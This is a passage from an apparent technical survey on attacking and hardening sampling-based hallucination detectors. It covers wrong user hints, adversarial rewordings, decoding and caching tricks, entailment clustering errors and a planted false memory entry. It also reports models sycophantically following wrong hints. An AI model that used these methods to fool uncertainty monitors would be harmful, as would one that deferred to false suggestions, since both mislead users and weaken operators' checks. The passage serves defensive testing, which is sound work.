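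Simhi and colleagues compared the sets of questions that produced high-certainty errors under each introduction, measuring their overlap as a percentage of all the questions in either set. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the overlap was 7% to 27% across models and datasets, compared with 3% to 11% for randomly chosen errors. If the two sets are the same size, a 16% overlap means that about 28% of the questions in one are also in the other. Some questions are therefore vulnerable under both framings, but an attacker usually can't assume that a question that fails under one will fail under another.

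In a separate test of abstention, Simhi and colleagues counted the errors on known questions that passed a fitted threshold. A score based on the diversity of sampled outputs let through more of these errors than first-token probability or predictive entropy, which averages the improbability of the sampled answers. Bakman and colleagues got a more favourable result for sampling, but they measured how well the scores ranked all answers. A threshold that passes more errors may also reject fewer right answers, so Simhi and colleagues' result doesn't show that sampling is worse overall.

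### Answers suggested by the user

A hint should affect the clusters more directly, because it raises the probability of one answer in every draw, much as a passage that asserts an answer does. Models often agree with a user who is wrong, which is called sycophancy. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) studied its effect on confidence by adding a suggested answer to 3,900 reasoning and knowledge questions, sometimes with a statement that the user was about 20% or 80% sure. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with no suggestion.

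| Model | Right hint | Wrong hint | Wrong hint, 20% sure | Wrong hint, 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +19.9 | −16.4 | −15.3 | −17.8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | +30.1 | −6.8 | −6.7 | −8.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +30.2 | −19.7 | −17.5 | −20.3 |

The user's stated confidence changed the loss in accuracy by only two or three points, so naming an answer mattered much more than sounding sure about it. Wrong hints had a larger effect when the models had to predict how an unfinished conversation would end, lowering accuracy by 21 to 45 points across four models. Only 1.5% of the explanations analyzed from Qwen2-72B mentioned relying on the user's suggestion, so reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to detect the influence.

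Sicilia and colleagues measured uncertainty using token probability and the model's own numerical confidence rating, not agreement across samples. They converted both into probabilities of being right and calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. The Brier score usually improved or barely changed when users made suggestions, and Sicilia and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates are generally robust to such suggestions.

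That conclusion doesn't apply well to an attack on a deployed detector. They refitted the conversion whenever they changed the share of correct suggestions, whereas an operator would normally set it before the attack. The Brier score can also improve just because accuracy changes. Always predicting the average accuracy $\mu$ gives a score of $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is 0.25 when accuracy is 50% but 0.16 when it is 20%. A hint that makes a model reliably wrong could therefore improve the Brier score without making the confidence measure more informative.

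To account for this, Sicilia and colleagues also report a skill score, which measures the improvement over always predicting the average. With the standard conversion, token probability explained only 2.0% to 6.5% of the variation in correctness on these questions. They then proposed a conversion that also takes account of the user's behaviour:

$$\ln\frac{\hat P}{1-\hat P} = \alpha Z + \beta + \gamma_1^{\top} u + Z\,\gamma_2^{\top} u$$

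Here $Z$ is the raw confidence measure, $\hat P$ is the estimated probability that the answer is right, and $u$ records whether the user suggested an answer and how confident they claimed to be. The Greek letters are fitted parameters. This adjustment raised the skill score from 2.0% to 13.1% when every suggestion was right, but only from 6.5% to 7.3% when every suggestion was wrong. A sampling-based detector could use a separate threshold for prompts that suggest an answer. But a threshold fitted to ordinary users, who are often right, could fail against an attacker who supplies only wrong suggestions.

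The mixture model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how hints might affect entropy. If $w$ is the share of draws that adopt the wrong hint, accuracy falls from $A$ to $(1-w)A$. With an initial accuracy of 50%, falls of 7 to 20 points imply an average $w$ between 0.14 and 0.39. If $w$ were about this size on every question, the hints would often raise entropy and make the attack easier to catch. But the average could be the same if the model always followed the hint on a few questions and never did on the others. On those few questions, the samples would agree on the wrong answer. Repeated sampling is needed to distinguish these cases.

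### Rewordings that keep the meaning

A filter that looks for hints and unusual instructions may miss a harmful rewording, which can look like any other question. *SECA* searches for such rewordings with two language models. One proposes rewordings, and the other rejects any that add or omit information, change the meaning or have a different right answer. The search keeps the candidates for which the attacked model gives the highest probability to a chosen wrong option, then rewords those again. It stops when that probability reaches a preset level or after a set number of rounds.

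*SECA* tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT families on 347 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. All seven models gave the right option the highest probability on the original wording. *SECA* reports higher attack success than existing methods, with almost no violations of its rules on meaning and readability. Successful rewordings tended to be longer and use a wider vocabulary, so the harmless version in a paired test should match them in both length and vocabulary.

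*SECA* does not aim at agreement between samples, but in this format the quantity it maximises is closely related. The model gives its option letter before its explanation, so at a temperature of 1, the probability $p$ of the wrong letter is also the expected share of samples that choose it. If the remaining probability is all on the right option, the entropy over the letters is

$$H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

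With two options, the entropy is 0.69 nats when the wrong option's probability $p$ is 0.5, 0.50 at $p = 0.8$ and 0.06 at $p = 0.99$. An attack that stops as soon as the wrong option overtakes the right one therefore leaves the entropy close to its maximum. If the search continues until $p$ exceeds 0.8, the entropy falls below a threshold of 0.5 nats, even though the attacker never computed an uncertainty score. Both outcomes count as successful attacks, so a tester who repeats the experiment should record the final probability for every question.

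Semantic entropy matters most for free-form answers, where an attacker can't just raise the probability of one answer letter. *REALISTA* (ICML 2026) extends the attack to this setting. It builds a set of valid rewordings for each question, represents them as directions in the model's internal space, and searches over combinations of them. It reports success against large reasoning models that give free-form answers, where earlier realistic attacks failed. This weakens the case that rewording threatens only multiple-choice systems. But the attack is designed to elicit hallucinations, and it could succeed while the samples remain divided among several false answers.

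Ordinary repeated sampling can't show that an error depends on the wording, because every sample uses the same prompt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a "semantic illusion" if the model answers the original prompt wrongly but gets at least one equivalent rewording right. It reserves "confabulation" for errors that persist under every rewording and every plausible decoding setting. Farquhar and colleagues use the word in almost the opposite way, for errors that change with the random seed. An attack in the style of *SECA* produces semantic illusions by construction, because the model answers the unmodified question correctly.

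The classification also depends on how many rewordings a tester tries. If a model has a 5% chance of answering each rewording correctly, and the results are independent, it has a 64% chance of answering at least one of twenty correctly. Testers who report how many errors depend on wording should therefore also report how many rewordings they tried, and preferably the share that the model answered correctly.

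## Changes to decoding settings and sample count

Hints and rewordings change the probabilities that the model gives to its answers. Decoding settings only change how the software samples from those probabilities, but someone who controls the settings can make ten sampled answers agree without changing the prompt.

A system's operator usually controls the decoding settings and sample count, through a configuration file or the code that calls the model. The model provider can also change a default, restrict which values callers can set, or reuse stored replies. Some applications pass a user's parameters to the model, so that user can change the settings too. Ordinary chat users don't have this access, so in many systems a mistake or an attempt to save money is a more likely threat than a deliberate attack.

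The experiments below show how scores respond to changes in decoding settings and sample count. None involved an attacker, so applying their results to manipulation is an inference.

### Temperature

For an answer that is a single token, the effect of temperature has an exact formula. If the model gives answer $k$ the probability $p_k$ at a temperature of 1, then sampling at temperature $T$ uses

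$$p_T(k) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the probabilities, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. The table applies the formula to a model that gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | Chance that ten draws all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.08 | under 0.1% |
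| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 94% |

A is the most likely answer at every temperature. If A is wrong, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 nats would probably withhold it at a temperature of 1, but at 0.25 the underlying entropy is below the threshold.

Raising the temperature produces false doubt in the same way. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.06 and 0.04. The entropy over these answers rises from 0.39 nats at a temperature of 1 to 0.85 nats at a temperature of 2, so the detector starts to withhold an answer that the model reliably gives under its normal settings.

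Temperature changes some scores proportionally more than others, so it can also change their order. A model split evenly between two answers has an entropy of 0.69 nats at any temperature. A model that gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each has an entropy of 0.94 nats, which falls to 0.28 when the temperature drops from 1 to 0.5. A tester should therefore record both the average score and the AUROC at each temperature. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sets up its temperature test this way for a token-level uncertainty score.

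### Longer answers

Longer answers don't follow the formula exactly, because the software applies it and rescales the probabilities at each token. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. After X, two endings are equally likely, and after Y there is only one, so the three complete answers have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, applying the formula to complete answers would raise the probability of the Y answer to 0.47, but applying it token by token lowers it to 0.31. This happens because the lower temperature makes X more likely at the first token and leaves its two endings equally likely.

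A second complication is that lowering the temperature can change which cluster of answers is largest. Suppose a model expresses "Rome" in six wordings, each starting with a different token of probability 0.1, and "Milan" in one wording whose first token has probability 0.4. At a temperature of 1, Rome is the more common meaning, with 60% of the draws. At 0.5, Milan accounts for 73%, because its probability is concentrated in a single wording. As the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5, semantic entropy rises from 0.67 nats to a peak of 0.69 at a temperature of about 0.77, then drops to 0.59.

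In this example, the greedy answer is Milan even though most samples at a temperature of 1 mean Rome. A low temperature can therefore change which answer wins a self-consistency vote, as well as how confident the model appears.

### Truncation, seeds and stored replies

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen value $p$ and discards the rest before each draw. If answers A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a top-p of 0.9 keeps all three. A top-p of 0.8 removes C and lowers the entropy to 0.66 nats, and a top-p of 0.5 leaves only A.

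Truncation interacts with temperature because software commonly applies the temperature first. At a temperature of 0.4, A and B together have a probability of 0.93, so a top-p of 0.9 now removes C. This lowers the entropy from 0.75 to 0.52 nats. The model would originally have given C in one draw out of five, but C can no longer appear, however many samples the detector takes.

Reusing a random seed can remove all variation between samples. A random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. If a service resets the seed to the same value before every request, ten identical requests will normally return the same answer, and the entropy will be zero. Using ten different fixed seeds avoids this problem and makes a test easier to repeat.

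A reply cache, which returns a stored reply when the same request comes in again, has the same effect. A detector that sends ten identical requests may receive one real draw and nine copies. If only three of the ten are real draws, the chance of missing an alternative with probability 0.1 rises from 35% to 73%. Prompt caching reuses only the model's calculations on the prompt and still draws a new answer each time, so it is harmless here.

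### How many samples

An alternative answer with probability $p$ is absent from all $M$ samples with probability $(1-p)^M$. The table gives this probability for a model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, with a true entropy of 0.33 nats. It also gives the average discrete semantic entropy estimate and the score when exactly one sample disagrees.

| Samples | Chance of missing the alternative | Average estimated entropy (nats) | Score with one dissenting sample (nats) |
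|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The average entropy estimate is too low at every sample size, and the error is largest with five samples. But a single dissenting answer raises the estimate more in a small sample. A threshold of 0.4 nats would flag one dissent in five but not one in ten. Using fewer samples therefore makes estimates noisier as well as lower on average, and some questions that used to pass will now exceed the threshold.

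In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured this bias on real answers. They tested five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four question sets, sampling at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. A model's true semantic entropy is unknown, so they used the probability-weighted estimate from 100 samples as a reference. At the usual sample sizes, discrete semantic entropy was too low on average. The probability-weighted version was too low by a similar amount, so access to token probabilities doesn't solve the problem.

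### A correction borrowed from ecology

The missing answers resemble a known problem in ecology, where a field survey finds some of the species in an area and researchers want to estimate how many it missed. McCabe and colleagues call the number of different meanings a model could give its semantic alphabet size. One estimate uses the number of clusters that contain a single answer, $f_1$. If $K$ clusters appear among $M$ samples, the estimated alphabet size is

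$$\hat S = \frac{K M}{M - f_1}$$

Many one-answer clusters suggest that further sampling would turn up more meanings. The formula fails when every answer has its own cluster, because it then divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second count, which comes from the entailment model's probabilities for each pair of answers and need not be a whole number. Their hybrid method uses the larger of the two counts, or the second alone when the first is undefined. It then corrects the entropy:

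$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{hybrid}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{q_k \ln q_k}{1-(1-q_k)^M}, \qquad q_k = \frac{K}{\hat S}\cdot\frac{n_k}{M}$$

The factor $K/\hat S$ shrinks each cluster's share to leave room for meanings that the sample missed. The denominator is the chance that a cluster with share $q_k$ appears at least once in $M$ draws. Dividing by it gives more weight to rare clusters, to account for similarly rare ones that did not appear.

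When nine of ten answers agree and one differs, $\hat S$ is 2.2, provided the second count is no higher, and the correction raises the estimate from 0.33 to 0.53 nats. For the model in the last table, the corrected estimate averages about 0.35 nats over all possible samples of ten, which is closer to the true value of 0.33 than the uncorrected average of 0.27.

The hybrid estimate from ten samples had the lowest mean squared error of the three discrete estimators in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the root mean squared error fell from 0.82 to 0.67 on HotpotQA, and from 1.30 to 0.89 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each. These errors are still large compared with a typical threshold. The reference is also somewhat biased because it comes from a finite sample.

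The correction also helped detect wrong answers. McCabe and colleagues ranked 11 uncertainty measures by how often each had the higher AUROC in head-to-head comparisons. The corrected entropy ranked fourth or fifth, while discrete and weighted semantic entropy both ranked between seventh and eleventh. The hybrid alphabet size, used on its own, ranked between first and fourth.

The correction can overshoot when a very rare answer appears early. This happened on three questions for Gemma-3-12B, where the reference entropy was below 0.05 but the corrected estimate was at least ten times as high. In the nine-to-one example, the corrected score would be 0.53 nats even if the dissenting answer's true probability were only 1%, which gives a true entropy of 0.06 nats. McCabe and colleagues also took the clusters as given. If the entailment model wrongly splits off an answer, the extra cluster increases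 the formula's estimate of unseen meanings, which raises the score further.

This method corrects for a small sample but not for a distorted distribution. At a temperature of 0.25, a perfect correction for the A, B and C example would return 0.45 nats, the entropy of the distorted distribution rather than the original one. At 0.1, all ten answers usually agree, so no cluster has only one answer and the first formula makes no correction. An operator who knows the temperature and the original token probabilities could reweight the samples, but reweighting can't restore an answer that was never sampled.

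### Measured effects of decoding methods

Decoding methods differ in more than temperature, and switching between them can change semantic entropy severalfold. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) compares three methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with ten outputs per question. The baseline is ordinary sampling at temperature 0.4 and top-p 0.9. Chain-of-thought decoding starts separate branches from the most likely first tokens and continues each one. Speculative sampling uses a small model to draft tokens, which the large model accepts or replaces.

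| Task | Ordinary sampling | Chain-of-thought decoding | Speculative sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a supplied passage) | 0.41 | 1.53 | not reported |
| XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 1.01 | 1.63 | 1.10 |
| HumanEval (programming problems) | 0.55 | 0.71 | not run |

On SQuAD, switching from the baseline to chain-of-thought decoding nearly quadrupled average semantic entropy and raised the average number of clusters from 1.86 to 5.07. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference changed much less, from 27.6% to 24.3%. An entropy threshold of 0.5 nats might suit the baseline but would withhold almost every answer produced by chain-of-thought decoding.

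Branching forces different first tokens into the sample even when one of them has nearly all the probability, so the spread of the branches reflects the method as well as the model. Semantic entropy calculated from these branches no longer estimates the entropy of the model's own answer distribution, and the higher score doesn't mean that the model knew less.

On HumanEval, entropy and performance rose together, with the share of problems solved within two attempts going from 34.3% to 51.0%. Indentation errors, which were common under ordinary sampling, fell from 165 to 6, accounting for more than half of the drop in total errors. The entropy figures for code are also less reliable, because the entailment model was trained on ordinary language and can be wrong about whether two programs do the same thing.

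Foodeei and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought decoding produces outputs with more varied meanings but lower predictive entropy, a measure based on token probabilities. That was true for summaries and code, but on SQuAD predictive entropy rose from 0.82 to 0.88. Changing the decoding method may therefore move a token-level score and a sampling-based score in the same direction or in opposite directions.

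A provider can use speculative sampling to speed up a model without telling operators. Its exact form leaves the output distribution unchanged. The small rise on XSum, from 1.01 to 1.10, is about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of 500 scores are independent, so it may be chance. An imperfect implementation could still alter the distribution, so operators have reason to rerun the detector's tests when a provider changes its decoding software.

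*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested temperature and sample count directly, but for its own estimator. This estimator queries a model with the same question about several copies of an image with slight random noise, clusters the answers, and measures how far apart the clusters are in meaning. On AOKVQA, a set of image questions that require outside knowledge, AUROC was best at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0, and lower temperatures reduced useful variety in the answers. The largest gains came from increasing the number of answers from 5 to 15–20, with little improvement after about 15.

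These numbers are a reasonable starting point for testing plain semantic entropy, but they don't establish its best settings. The noise gives this estimator a second source of variation, so plain semantic entropy, which lacks that noise, may depend more on temperature.

Huy and colleagues also found that random decoding can fail to reveal errors. They grouped a model's wrong answers to questions about misleading images by how certain its internal representation of the image was. Ordinary semantic entropy stayed low where the representation was certain, much as many of Liu's text questions kept a single cluster at higher temperatures.

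Some estimators get their variation from a source other than decoding, but they also have settings that affect their scores. TokUR adds small random changes to the model's weights and measures uncertainty from the resulting token probabilities. In a test on GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues found that its uncertainty scores rose steadily as these changes grew, then sharply once the noise setting passed about 0.2. Overly large changes also made the scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Anyone who can edit the noise setting can shift the scores, much as they could by editing the temperature.

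### Operational checks

A score is hard to interpret later without the settings that produced it. The system should log the model version, temperature, top-p, any other truncation, length limit, seeds and number of replies with every score. It should also log the cluster sizes, because a score of zero could come from ten agreeing answers or from a run in which nine of the ten requests failed. If the provider reports whether a reply came from a cache, the system should log that too.

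The threshold needs to be calibrated with the same decoding settings and number of samples that are used in deployment. Even at a temperature of 1, published results don't all sample from the same distribution, because Farquhar and colleagues cut off unlikely tokens and McCabe and colleagues did not. The threshold must be recalibrated after any change to the settings, even one that seems to affect only speed or cost.

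The detector should draw its samples through a separate, fixed configuration that users can't edit, so that they can change the temperature for the answer they read without changing the uncertainty score. But the score can then understate the risk that this answer is wrong. In the earlier example of a model that is right 90% of the time, a user who sets the temperature to 2 will see a wrong answer in 32% of draws, while the detector still reports 0.39 nats, the entropy at a temperature of 1. The system should therefore check that the displayed answer belongs to the largest cluster, and treat it as uncertain if it doesn't.

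Detector requests should bypass any reply cache. A documented option to turn off caching is better than adding a random string to each prompt, which may also bypass the cache but could affect the answers.

Operators can test for duplicate replies by regularly sending a control question that normally produces varied text. Ten identical paragraphs suggest a fixed seed, a cache or a temperature near zero, although ten identical short answers such as "Paris" are normal. If the most common wording of the control answer has a probability of 0.2, ten independent samples would all produce it about once in ten million trials.

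A control question can also reveal a smaller change in temperature. If its main answer normally appears in 50% of draws, that share has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points over 200 draws. If the temperature fell to 0.5 and the answers followed the A, B and C example, the share would rise to 66%, well outside the normal range. The control requests must take the same route as the detector's real requests, or a change that affects only real traffic would go unnoticed.

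## False doubt from varied wording and split clusters

Semantic entropy depends on how the entailment model sorts the answers, even when ten are drawn at the right settings. If it puts answers with the same meaning in different clusters, the score rises even though the answers agree. The score also rises when a question has several acceptable answers and the language model gives more than one. In that case the clusters may be correct, so a better entailment model would not help.

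### What a split does to the score

Ten answers that all mean "Rome" should form one cluster, with a score of 0. If the entailment model sorts them into five clusters of two, the score is $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats. If it gives each answer its own cluster, the score is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats, the same as for ten unrelated guesses.

Splits can only raise the entropy. Let $C$ be an answer's true meaning and $D$ the cluster in which the answer lands. If every clustering mistake is a split, then

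$$H(D) = H(C) + H(D \mid C)$$

Suppose nine of ten answers are right and one is wrong, which gives a true entropy of 0.33 nats. If the nine right answers are split into three clusters of three, the split adds $0.9 \ln 3 = 0.99$ nats of false doubt. This raises the score to 1.31 nats, and self-consistency falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

Occasional mistakes add up because the procedure compares each new answer with an earlier one. Suppose ten answers all mean the same thing, and the entailment model fails to match each later answer to the first one with a fixed, independent probability. The table shows how often this produces stray answers.

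| Chance of missing a match | No strays (score 0) | One stray (0.33 nats) | Two or more (at least 0.50 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| 10% | 39% | 39% | 23% |
| 20% | 13% | 30% | 56% |

With a threshold of 0.5 nats, raising the miss rate from 10% to 20% more than doubles the share of perfectly consistent answers that the detector withholds. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because an oddly phrased answer that fails to match one other will probably fail to match more.

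Some implementations divide the entropy by $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of clusters found, so splitting a cluster can lower the score instead of raising it. Two clusters of five answers have the maximum score of 1. If the entailment model wrongly splits one answer off, leaving clusters of 5, 4 and 1, the score falls to 0.86. Any even split scores 1, whether it has two clusters or ten. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of samples avoids this problem.

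### Why equivalent answers separate

Added detail is probably the easiest cause of split clusters for an attacker to provoke. Two answers match only if each follows from the other, so "Rome, where she had lived since 1931" doesn't match "Rome, after a long illness". The entailment model is right about these sentences, but only the city needed to be compared. If three optional details each appear in half of the answers, independently of one another, two answers contain the same set of details only one time in eight. An instruction that asks for background could therefore raise the uncertainty score without changing the main claim. Liu found that entailment models separated answers with different supporting details, which fits this explanation, although no attacker was involved.

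Longer answers have more room for such details and may also exceed the entailment model's input limit. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) caps some pairs of answers at 100 tokens in total, shortening the longer answer first. It applies this cap to AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions whose answers are usually short. With paragraph-length answers, the cut could remove a statement that both answers share, which would split them into separate clusters, or the only statement on which they differ, which would put them in the same cluster.

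Differences in format or language may also split clusters. An entailment model may fail to match "5 km" with "5,000 metres", or two dates that are the same day written in different formats. A model trained mainly on English may fail to match an English answer with the same answer in French. These are inferences about how the models work, and a builder can test them on a few dozen pairs of matching answers.

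The evidence is better for hedges and refusals. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) audited clusters formed by a large DeBERTa model on short question answering. Claude 4.5 checked whether each cluster held a single meaning and different clusters had different meanings, and people then reviewed its judgments. The clusters were 94% accurate. Most errors separated answers that expressed the same lack of information in different words, often in long refusals or remarks about being unsure.

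The error rate among hesitant answers can therefore be much higher than the 6% average. If a detector already sets uncertainty to its maximum when most answers are refusals, splitting those refusals into separate clusters doesn't change the score. But a prompt that causes the model to hedge in varied ways, while every answer still names Rome, could raise the score without triggering that rule.

Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) report that short answers with the same meaning can also be split into separate clusters. In an experiment for their systematic review, *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, they used DeBERTa to cluster ten sampled answers per question. They conclude that missed entailments produced too many clusters and inflated the entropy, particularly for short TriviaQA answers, where similar wording does not reliably indicate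 shared meaning.

They don't report how often this happened, and their results don't show whether it caused the poor detection. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.56 for Mistral-7B. On Natural Questions, it had 0.58 and 0.51, so detection on TriviaQA was worse for Llama but better for Mistral. They also converted entropy to confidence by dividing by the logarithm of the number of clusters, which could distort the ranking by itself.

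### Entailment models and paraphrases

Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) measured how often rewording changes an entailment model's verdict in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*. They took sentence pairs from older entailment tests, reworded one or both sentences with a paraphrasing model, and had people check that the meaning stayed the same. Across 1,126 reworded pairs, five models changed their verdict on 8% to 17%. RoBERTa, a relative of the DeBERTa models used for clustering, changed 8%, and GPT-3 changed 10%. When both sentences were reworded, which is closer to clustering, where every answer has its own wording, the three strongest models changed their verdict on 12% to 14% of pairs.

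When RoBERTa's original verdict was correct, rewording changed it 5.5% of the time. If each direction of an equivalence check failed independently at that rate, the check would miss $1 - 0.945^2$, or about 11%, of true matches. The earlier table suggests that this would push roughly a quarter of perfectly consistent questions past 0.5 nats. This estimate is rough because the test pairs were premises and conclusions rather than equivalent answers.

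More varied rewording seems to make models less consistent. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 human paraphrases of problems about whether new information strengthens a conclusion or which explanation is more plausible. Given two paraphrases of the same problem, a DeBERTa model was right on both or wrong on both 80% to 87% of the time. A RoBERTa model was less consistent on human paraphrases than on machine-written ones in three of four datasets, and the human paraphrases differed more from the originals. Tests built from automatic paraphrases may therefore underestimate how often real answers are split into separate clusters.

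Srikanth and colleagues also tried checking their paraphrases with entailment models, but found the models too strict. They wanted to accept pairs such as "The man got a discount" and "The man saved 10% with a coupon", which describe the same situation without being strictly equivalent, as sampled answers often do.

*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) sets up a more adversarial test. A language model rewords one sentence of an entailment problem, and the test keeps the rewording only if the entailment model judges that it and the original entail each other. A consistent model should then give the same verdict on the reworded problem. This helps find failures of transitivity, which make clusters depend on the order of the answers. But the test discards the paraphrases that split clusters, because the model doesn't recognise them as equivalent to the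 original.

None of these experiments searched for wording that maximises semantic entropy. An attacker who tried many instructions and kept the one that caused the most splits would presumably raise entropy more than ordinary paraphrases do. But the attacker has only indirect control over the splits, because the answering model writes the sentences that the entailment model compares.

### Questions with several adequate answers

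Some questions have several acceptable answers with different meanings. In *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) use the example "What is a date?", where "date" could mean a fruit, a day or a romantic meeting. A model that gives all three answers may be correct each time, but its semantic entropy is high.

They propose measuring the share of samples that are adequate, meaning acceptable under some plausible reading of the question. They call this estimate PROBAR:

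$$\mathrm{PROBAR}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{a judge accepts } y_n \text{ as an answer to } x]$$

Ten adequate answers split evenly across five clusters have a semantic entropy of 1.61 nats but a PROBAR of 1. If all ten answers are identical and nonsensical, semantic entropy is 0, and PROBAR is also 0 if the judge correctly labels them inadequate.

Ilia and Aziz tested both scores on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, drawing ten samples per prompt. The models answered questions about a supplied passage, answered ambiguous factual questions from AmbigQA, and predicted the next word of a text. PROBAR had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in most settings. One exception was the 13-billion-parameter model on AmbigQA, where the models' answers varied mostly in wording.

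For 50 ambiguous questions about passages, people also clustered the answers by hand. PROBAR still did better than semantic entropy computed from these clusters, even when a language model judged adequacy for PROBAR, so better clustering would not have closed the gap. The gap could be different for ordinary semantic entropy, though, because the comparison divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of clusters.

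PROBAR avoids this kind of false doubt by using a judge that can recognise acceptable answers. The judge used for the passage questions agreed with human labels on 76% to 77% of answers. PROBAR also did better on the unambiguous questions, which Ilia and Aziz attribute to its ability to catch confident errors. Agreement among answers can't reveal those errors on its own, so the improvement must come from information that the judge adds. Depending on the judge is also a weakness, because a judge that relies on a poisoned passage will probably accept the false answer that the passage supports.

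An attacker could exploit ambiguity by removing a detail that identifies the intended answer, such as the year in a question about a minimum wage. The resulting doubt is false if a figure for any year would meet the user's need, because the detector then blocks a good answer. But if the user needs the 2015 figure, the high uncertainty score is a reasonable signal to ask for clarification. A tester should therefore list the acceptable answers to the manipulated question before sampling. Otherwise, the test may count a sensible request for clarification as a detector failure.

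### Different answers in one cluster

The reverse mistake is to put different answers in the same cluster. If five answers are "Rome" and five are "Milan", the true entropy is 0.69 nats, but merging them gives 0. If the displayed answer is wrong, the result is false certainty. A merge hides the disagreement, as a lower temperature does, but the sampled answers still differ, so an operator who logs them can find the mistake later.

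Looser matching rules make splits less likely and merges more likely. Under the one-way rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biography claims, the score can also depend on the order of the answers. Suppose one answer says "Italy", five say "Rome" and four say "Milan". If "Italy" comes first, both city names match it because each implies it, so all ten answers form one cluster and the score is 0. If "Rome" comes first, "Italy" joins it, "Milan" opens a second cluster, and the score is 0.67 nats. Reclustering the answers in several random orders takes little computation and would reveal this problem.

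Clustering by embeddings may also merge too much, because sentences that differ only in a name or number can have similar embeddings. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment model with SimCSE, an encoder trained to place similar sentences close together and different ones further apart, and joins the question to each answer before encoding it. The added context helps with very short answers, but if the question is long and the answers are single words, most of each encoded text is identical. In Liu's results, answers fell into a single cluster much more often with embeddings than with entailment models, so the choice between them can matter a great deal.

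Wrong splits and wrong merges can also cancel out in the average entropy. If a detector splits 10% of consistent answers and merges 10% of inconsistent ones, its average might stay close to the true value even though the scores for both kinds of question are less accurate. Auditors therefore have to count the two errors separately.

### The consistent minority effect

Split clusters can also change which answer wins a vote. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, calls this the consistent minority effect and measures it in an assistant that stores memories from earlier conversations and answers questions about a fictional company's policies. Its memory held ten true entries and one false entry planted by an attacker with a legitimate account. For each question, the system ran Claude Haiku 4.5 five times, each time with five entries chosen at random from the eleven, and then took a vote.

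Each run had a 5/11 (45%) chance of including the false entry. Runs with the entry tended to produce the same specific claim, while runs without it often produced differently worded statements that the information was unavailable. Two matching false answers could therefore beat three differently worded refusals in a vote that compared the text of the answers.

In one pass over 15 scenarios, the false answer won 93.3% of the text-matching votes. Sharma then had a language model label each of the same answers as correct, malicious or neither, and took a vote over the labels. The false answer won 13.3% of these votes, so changing how the votes were counted changed the outcome in 12 scenarios.

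The second figure was low partly by chance. Over 450 trials, the false answer won 37.8% of the label votes, with a 95% confidence interval of 33.4% to 42.3%. This is close to the theoretical maximum of 41.5%, the chance that the false entry appears in at least three of five runs. Sharma did not repeat the text vote with that many trials, so the exact benefit is uncertain. With three false entries, the false answer won 92.7% of the label votes, because it was usually in the majority.

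Sharma also argues that a false answer can win with a single occurrence if all the clean answers differ. Every answer then has one vote, and the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties. Two occurrences would win outright, and the false entry appears in at least two of the five runs about 75% of the time.

This effect differs from false certainty because the uncertainty score can still be high. With two matching false answers and three different refusals, self-consistency is 0.4 and discrete semantic entropy is 1.33 nats, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 nats would withhold the false answer. If the detector grouped the refusals correctly, the entropy would fall to 0.67 nats and the most common response would be a refusal. The danger is greatest in systems that show the most common answer without checking its share of the samples.

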